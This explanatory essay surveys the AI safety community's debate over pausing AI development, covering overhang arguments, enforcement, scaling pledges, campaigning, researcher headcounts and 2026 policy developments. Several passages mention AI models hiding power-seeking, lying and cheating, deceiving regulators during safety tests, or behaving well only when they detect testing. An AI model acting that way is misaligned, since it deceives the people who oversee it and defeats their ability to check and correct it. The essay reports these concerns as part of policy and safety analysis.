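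Belrose was optimistic about alignment partly because of what she called the white box argument. Parents mostly raise decent children even though nobody can inspect or adjust every connection in a human brain, whereas developers can read and change every connection in a neural network. During training, an algorithm works out which small change to each connection would most improve the model's score, and makes it. She argued that a secret plan to kill people would not improve the score, so training would almost certainly weaken such a plan.

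Several readers replied that training rewards good behaviour, but a model can behave well for bad reasons. Planning and gathering knowledge help with many tasks, and a very capable planner might conclude that it should seek power and hide that it was doing so. Researchers could not yet reliably tell whether a model would behave well everywhere or only in situations like those in its training. Belrose agreed that everything depended on how models behave in new situations, but thought language models gave good reason for optimism. The lying and cheating by models that prompted Bengio to found LawZero make that optimism harder to share, though they don't show that developers cannot correct such behaviour.

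Supporters of a pause could also accept her point about feedback and choose a different date. Alexander described a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had much better models to study. It would last almost as long as the careful developers' lead. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for a little under two years and still be first. But people may not know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how large the lead is. Alexander reported that supporters therefore wanted to be very conservative about both.

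One response to Belrose rejected her assumption that those who want a moratorium must prove their case. Most technologies have almost no chance of causing a global catastrophe, so the usual presumption in favour of a new technology does not obviously cover AI. Policy researcher David Manheim concluded from the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

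### Would AI leap ahead when a pause ended?

Belrose also feared the "overhang" that Shah had warned about, a sudden leap when a pause ends and developers start using better chips all at once. She noted that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. The leap might leave researchers no time to find and correct mistakes.

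By the same formula, hardware would improve by about 15% during the six months the pause letter asked for, and by about 74% in two years. The argument is therefore weak against a short pause but much stronger against a long one. Limits on chips, which Grace had suggested, would weaken the argument further, but Belrose thought they would be politically much harder to impose because people use the same hardware for games, science and business. She expected governments to end a pause abruptly or chaotically, under pressure from countries that had not paused.

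Ngo later attacked the way people in AI companies used such arguments. He wrote that they would defend speeding up whichever part of AI progress they worked on and assume that something else would limit overall progress. Sam Altman had told him that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo was shocked when he later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware supply that was supposed to be the danger. Altman's inconsistency is a reason to distrust him on this subject, but it does not affect Belrose's arithmetic, and she was not trying to justify building anything.

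The overhang argument still has supporters. In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a writer who is apparently the philosopher William MacAskill leans towards thinking that faster AI development now is mildly good. The writer argues that if AI begins to improve itself while chips are still relatively scarce, the shortage will limit how far it gets, and society will also wake up to AI sooner. But the writer reports changing sides repeatedly on this question, and supports slowing down later, once AI is improving itself rapidly.

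### How much power would it take to enforce a pause?

Belrose listed ways in which a pause by only some countries could go wrong. The least careful researchers might work remotely for laboratories in other countries. Illegal projects could rent computers abroad, while developers who obeyed the law could still use loopholes, for instance by building a model that had fewer connections than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. Governments outside the agreement would see a chance to overtake its members, and the members might be tempted to attack them. A global pause would avoid some of these problems, but she thought states were very unlikely to agree on one, and that a global authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

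Matthew Barnett developed this last point. He was unsure about a brief pause, but thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Temporary bans can last longer than planned. For example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. A pause on AI might be especially hard to end, because regulators have no way to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, and because a growing overhang would make restarting more frightening every year.

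Keeping the ban in force would also become harder. Barnett reasoned from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ calculations. That much computing cost only around $1 million in 2023, although nobody yet knew how to use it so efficiently. If an international ban made chips 11 times as expensive, but the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, the price would return to its old level within about a decade. Better methods would lower the cost of training further. In computer vision, by one estimate, the computing power needed for a given result had halved about every nine months.

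Barnett concluded that a long pause in AI development would probably require a world government and something like a global police state, because stopping progress for decades would mean watching researchers everywhere and suppressing the exchange of ideas. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was nearly strong enough. He also considered the harm of waiting, including cures for disease that would come too late for people now alive. He was more sympathetic to licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance.

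Zach Stein-Perlman answered that people would give up a long pause if it really required totalitarianism. He therefore thought that campaigning for a long pause would hardly make totalitarianism more likely, and that most of the campaign's benefits would come from shorter or milder restrictions. Barnett was suspicious of any argument that it is good to campaign for something bad because the campaign will fail. But Stein-Perlman was recommending a limited pause, which he thought was good.

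Manheim wanted strong, lasting restrictions, with exceptions for any system whose developers could show that it was safe. Regulators would approve small models and minor new uses with little review, and examine the most powerful systems carefully. He thought governments had to build a "stop button" before they needed it. On enforcement, he pointed to arms-control treaties and to the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thought that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding, and that none has led to global tyranny. Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), also favoured a pause through an agreement among countries and international corporations.

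Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail when states don't sign or obey them. But he shared some of Barnett's fear that a ban might last. His example was California, which has more or less managed to ban new houses without a police state, something few people would have predicted a century ago. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of disaster or severe decline within a century without AI at over 50%, so he preferred short, carefully designed pauses.

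These worries became more practical in 2026, when a series of incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, led some in the community to think a pause or slowdown was fairly likely. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes how one supporter of a pause became more wary after thinking about the incentives involved.

### Promises to stop when danger appears

In October 2023 Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy, defended responsible scaling policies, a middle position in which companies would promise to test their models for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model came close to having such an ability before adequate safeguards were ready, the company would stop. Both men thought voluntary promises were not enough and hoped they would lead to regulation.

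Christiano and Karnofsky both saw merit in a pause. Christiano thought a worldwide, well-enforced pause that also covered chips would reduce the danger further, but the world did not agree to make this a priority. Karnofsky would have chosen such a pause immediately if it had been up to him. He was less sure about a partial pause, and saw conditional promises as a compromise that people with milder fears could accept. His marriage to Anthropic's president also gave him a personal connection to the subject.

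The compromise avoids Belrose's objection that a pause would come too early to be useful, but it depends on testers noticing the danger in time. Alexander pointed out that a deceptive AI might trick regulators into thinking it was safe, and that a sufficiently powerful one might be dangerous even during testing. Anyone who expects either problem will want to pause development well before the warning signs appear. The companies would also judge their own models, at least until governments took over.

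Companies adopted the idea quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below them. But in April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which means one company's carelessness can lower another's standards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause.

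Alexander's surgical pause helps explain why these promises were fragile. A company with a two-year lead can spend most of it on safety and still finish first, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind loses its lead if it stops for longer than that. Voluntary promises might have worked for a single dominant developer, but the race had made that less likely. Christiano and Karnofsky's hope for regulation is therefore the part of their position that has held up best, and Anthropic's chief executive has since joined the call for government help.

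### Expert advice and public anger

Stephen Clare made a more tactical objection in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023). He compared campaigners for a pause with people who oppose new housing near their homes. Those people rarely say they are against housing, only that it should be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which hardly anyone can argue with. Elmore's slogan, "Pause AI", made a clear demand, which also made it easier to oppose.

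Advising politicians, the quieter alternative, also had problems by 2025. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Anton Leicht argued that it had worked in 2023 because politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and badly wanted someone to explain it. Experts from the AI safety community did so and added their warnings. His main example was Rishi Sunak, whose meetings with these experts helped produce Britain's AI Safety Institute and international summit.

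Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI, though they often didn't, and they no longer saw the experts as neutral. Anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that had divided the industry. American conservatives associated AI safety with the Biden administration, and Democrats did little to defend it, even after Vice-President JD Vance rejected safety as the theme of the AI summits. In polls, people supported safety rules but did not name AI safety among the issues that mattered most to them.

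Leicht warned against simply renaming the cause "AI security", because politicians would recognise the same people with the same proposals. He also advised against seeking quick victories in state legislatures, because a badly written law would achieve little and opponents would blame the safety movement for every company the law hurt. He thought the movement could not count on a minor disaster to change politicians' minds, since AI might go well until it went catastrophically wrong. He did not regret approaching governments in 2023, which he thought had succeeded, but he believed the same methods would now fail.

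*The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, 2026), an article on an AI news site, criticised the community for warning the public before it had built a broad coalition. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on the chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The article suggested the attack may have been a foreseeable result of alarming people without giving them an effective political outlet.

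One attack is very little evidence for that. The article itself points out that decades of dire warnings about the climate have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. It has better evidence that the movement was small. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. Yet voters were by then very unhappy about AI, and in one poll they viewed it more unfavourably, on balance, than the country's immigration enforcement agency.

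The article's remedy was a broader movement that also campaigned about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Leicht opposed this, telling Transformer that such a movement might stop campaigning about extinction. He also thought that a badly run movement could waste the experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replied that Congress would legislate on AI anyway and that the groups that organised would shape the law. Both could cite a 2025 survey in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. People who care mainly about extinction probably need allies to get it onto the agenda, but those allies would have little reason to keep it in a bill that had to be cut down.

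## Did reliance on technical work end?

Technical work kept growing while members of the AI safety community argued over whether to campaign. The most detailed public estimate, from September 2025, is that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, meaning policy research, work in government bodies and campaigning, grew from about 100 people to about 500, so its share of the field rose from a quarter to almost half.

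### People and organisations

In 2023 and 2024, people founded more technical groups than non-technical ones.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 |
| Full-time staff, 2025 estimate | 600 | 500 |
| New groups in 2023 and 2024 | 25 | 17 |
| Staff of those groups in 2025 | about 220 | about 180 |

The last two rows leave out MIRI, which moves from the technical list to the non-technical one in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is in both columns. The new technical groups include METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside the models.

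These are the 17 new non-technical groups, with their estimated staff in brackets.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning and advocacy | PauseAI (20), ControlAI (10) | AI Futures Project (5), CeSIA in France (5) |
| Research, standards and watchdogs | SaferAI (14), Safe AI Forum (8), AI Policy Institute (1) | CARMA (10), AI Whistleblower Initiative (5), Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5), Cosmos Institute (5), International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (3), AI Standards Lab (2), AI Lab Watch (1) |
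| Government bodies | British institute (25), American institute (10) | European AI Office (50) |

Almost half of the staff at these groups worked for the three government bodies in the bottom row, and only 40 worked for the new campaigning groups. Even with older organisations such as the Future of Life Institute included, about 80 people worked in campaigning and advocacy, roughly a sixth of all non-technical staff. Most of the others were researchers and officials, so public campaigning made up only a small part of the growth in non-technical work.

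The British institute also had about 50 technical staff, more than any other organisation in the count. They test advanced models for the government. Politicians' interest in AI safety thus created new technical jobs, and some people who had left purely technical institutes for government kept doing much the same work.

### How reliable are these figures?

The person who made the count searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites, publications and staff's LinkedIn pages to guess how many people worked full-time on safety at each. Some of the guesses were clearly off. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was listed with 10 technical staff, but one of its members put the number at about 18. A Cambridge centre was listed with 25 non-technical staff, but somebody there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced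 AI. The lists also missed several Chinese institutes and many academics who work on safety without calling it that. The non-technical list included OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic.

The comparison with 2022 is the least reliable part because the 2025 search was wider. In 2025, non-technical groups that already existed in 2022 had almost 300 staff, three times the 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Some of these groups had certainly hired people since 2022, but the earlier estimate had probably also missed many staff. The fivefold increase is therefore probably exaggerated.

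Founding dates are easier to establish than hiring dates. On both lists, groups that started in 2023 or later had about two thirds as many staff as the older groups, so new groups did not much change the balance between technical and non-technical work. Non-technical work gained a larger share of staff only if its older groups hired faster than the older technical groups. The count can't show whether they did, because its yearly figures assume that each group has had its present staff since it was founded. That assumption would give DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010.

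Google Scholar profiles do suggest that governance research grew fast. In 2022, 45 researchers described themselves there as working on AI governance, and by 2025 more than 300 did. Some had probably just added a fashionable label to work they were already doing.

Technical safety research may still have grown more slowly than the rest of the AI industry. By the count's estimate, the safety field's staff grew by about 21% a year. One reader compared this with OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 a few years later, and guessed that research to make AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year.

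### What did researchers believe?

A headcount shows what people worked on, but not whether they thought that work would be enough. Someone can study alignment every day and still believe that only governments can prevent a disaster.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the nonprofit FAR AI, reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, which research would reduce the danger most, and what mistakes the community had made. The interviewer also asked them to imagine that the community had prevented a catastrophe, and to explain how.

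Eight of the 17 interviewees named technical solutions and seven named regulation. Six thought the community would have spread concern for safety among AI developers, four mentioned a better scientific understanding of AI, and three wanted to slow development. Interviewees could give several answers. The interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone, so the nine who did not name technical solutions had not necessarily rejected them.

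The two most popular answers also overlapped. Five of the eight who named technical solutions meant thorough safety tests for the most advanced models, and the most common proposal for regulation was to require models to pass such tests before release. Without such a law, companies could ignore the results, and the tests would do little for the public. The law would in turn be of little use if nobody knew how to test for the right things.

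When asked about the most promising research, six of the 17 people chose mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal workings. Two others had a low opinion of it. Four chose tests of a model's outward behaviour, and four chose governance research. Three thought the community had historically neglected the public and governments as a route to safety. But three thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause, and only one supported doing so.

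The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and the variety of their views, and partly because they were easy to reach. The sample included Holly Elmore, Nora Belrose, David Krueger and Richard Ngo, who disagreed about almost everything. Nobody from MIRI was available. Their absence probably made the answers more favourable to technical work, since MIRI had just concluded that such work would come too late.

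Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe a larger survey of about 125 technical alignment researchers, whom they found mainly through LessWrong. The researchers generally did not think that existing research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the possible approaches well. Roughly two thirds supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models and about interpretability.

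So most of these researchers no longer relied on technical work alone, if they ever had, although technical work was their job. Most did not expect AGI within five years, so they were not in a great hurry. They were also more optimistic about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were. This doesn't contradict their other answers, because significant progress is a much lower bar than a solution.

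Berg and his co-authors work for AE Studio, a software company that pursues alignment ideas it considers neglected, and evidence that the field is off track would support that approach. The company has since used the survey in an open letter, where it wrote that fewer than one in ten researchers believed existing methods would solve the core problem before AGI. One person who gave up partway through the survey suspected that most of those who finished were junior. The company replied that about 80% of them had funding for their work, about three quarters had done it for more than a year, and 18% helped to lead an organisation.

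Neither the interviews nor the survey can show that opinions changed, because nobody asked the same people the same questions before November 2022.

### MIRI after January 2024

MIRI gave up technical work more completely than any other well-known organisation in the community, but its turn to policy and public communication produced few visible results for most of 2024. Its end-of-year update listed so few that one reader asked why anybody should donate. A member of MIRI's communications team answered that it had spent the year "revving up" by hiring people, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects.

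The largest of these was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and its supporters included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. According to MIRI, several members of the US Congress said the book had affected their thinking. MIRI also acknowledged that reviewers were divided and that it was too early to judge the book's effect.

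MIRI's governance team worked on what a halt would require. It studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power that matters for advanced AI, and drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. Team members also took part in the working groups that wrote a code of practice for the EU's AI Act, where they tried to make the rules cover the danger of misaligned AI. In late 2025 Malo Bourgon testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee, and his colleague Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how countries could verify an agreement on AI. These efforts have not yet led to the halt MIRI wants.

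MIRI changed what it spent its money on more than how much it spent. Its annual costs were between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for running the organisation. "Research" in this budget mostly means the governance team, though MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment work. The community's funding is hard to divide into technical and political spending partly because organisations can call either kind of work research.

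MIRI was unsure whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its political work. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, brought in $3.4 million, a little over half of its target but more than any of its earlier fundraisers. Just over half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but earlier donors provided 62% of what individuals gave. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. By 2026 MIRI was also running AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

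### Technical work at AI companies

The 2025 count found about 90 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, only 15% of its total. Readers who knew the companies thought the figure was too low. One said DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the count. Even by the count's lower figures, Anthropic's team of 40 was one of the largest anywhere. Company researchers can also work on models that outsiders cannot examine.

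The late 2025 Transformer article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers with persuading the AI companies they work for to set aside significant computing power for alignment. It also reports the fear that companies use such work for "safetywashing", that is, to look careful while they build ever more powerful models.

The researchers' own assessments are mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, told the FAR AI interviewer that mechanistic interpretability was "big if true", a speculative bet that would matter a great deal if it worked. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said his team now looked for safety problems in existing models and judged its methods by whether they helped with measurable tasks. One influence on him was Anthropic's study of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being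 tested, which matters because a model that can tell might behave well only during tests.

Anthropic's interpretability team was still publishing technical ideas in 2026. One item in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) concerns sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that researchers can try to interpret. The team asked readers to treat its findings like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

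Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told FAR AI's interviewer that it was hard to imagine success without interpretability, "unless we just get lucky". In September 2026 he and his colleague Samuel Marks responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had just resigned with a public warning that drew 153 million views in 36 hours. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said of Anthropic's work on superintelligence that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment". Marks said that senior employees at AI companies tended to be the most worried. *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, quotes both men.

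A few days later their chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, but over the preceding months Amodei had become convinced that investing in ways to prevent the risks was not enough. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei had all kept working on AI and on making it safe, but they no longer presented that work as sufficient protection.

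### Protests, petitions and new allies

By late 2025 a few activists had gone beyond the small demonstrations that Elmore and others began organising in 2023. Some held hunger strikes in the San Francisco area, Britain and India, targeting AI companies instead of governments. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer that a one-day protest would not put pressure on a company, and that doing so required "actually being annoying". Elmore said her group's protests were often very small because people who understood the issue tended not to like protesting.

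More people have signed public statements about AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until certain conditions are met. A July 2026 letter from AI company employees, which had 1,386 signatures by 6 October, asks only for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) warns against treating the two as one demand.

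Campaigners have also found allies with other concerns. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping people in charge of AI. So did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Anton Leicht had warned against a broad coalition like this one because he feared it would drop the issue of extinction. It is too early to know whether he was right.

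The Center for AI Safety tried to reach a much larger audience. In October 2026 it supported the launch of Team Human, a campaign by popular YouTube creators, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. In Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the creators "call for a global slowdown through international agreements." The campaign wants governments to monitor specialised chips, restrict when and how companies build advanced systems, and set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the same weeks the Center for AI Safety ran a songwriting contest about life with AI and co-hosted a retreat for actors and media executives.

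The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, which measures how many people could hear the message, but many people subscribe to several channels and few will have signed anything. The campaign says the creators took no payment for joining, but the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some of their videos about AI.

### Laws, and a voluntary accord

Governments took the community's advice most readily in 2023 and 2024, but have since reversed some of what they did. Transformer attributes the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) partly to safety advocates who worked inside regulatory bodies. By late 2025, President Trump had cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

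On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all three layers.

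In December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to form its internal team and hire its auditor. Minimum standards for the internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, and the directors' committees would aim to meet by then.

Six leading companies had thus agreed to several things that the pause letter had asked for, including outside audits. Amodei and Musk signed for their companies' benefit and with their rivals watching. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, adds that Trump expected them to press ahead and project optimism, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown.

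The accord's passage about models that break into computer systems followed a series of incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had themselves disclosed, so the AI safety community does not deserve the credit for the accord. The accord also shows how much political measures still depend on technical ones. An auditor can easily check whether a company has an internal team, but needs a reliable test to check whether a model is aligned.

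### The 2026 midterm elections

AI was prominent in the American midterm elections of November 2026, which the Democrats won by wide margins. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. People can oppose a nearby data centre for many reasons, so these results are poor evidence of how many voters feared losing control of AI.

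Supporters of stricter rules now had money for elections, though much less than their opponents. Public First, a network of campaign groups with ties to Anthropic, fought several primaries against Leading the Future, an industry network funded partly by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of Public First's groups spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, defeat a challenger. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that each network had backed candidates who went on to win in November, but both had largely stayed out of the general election. This makes it hard to attribute the Democrats' victory, or the result in any particular seat, to safety campaigners.

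The new Congress may nevertheless do more about AI than the old one. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings on safety incidents early in 2027. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. These would write into law much of what the companies promised in the accord. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 of the 435 members of the House, so they would still need Republican votes to reach either threshold.
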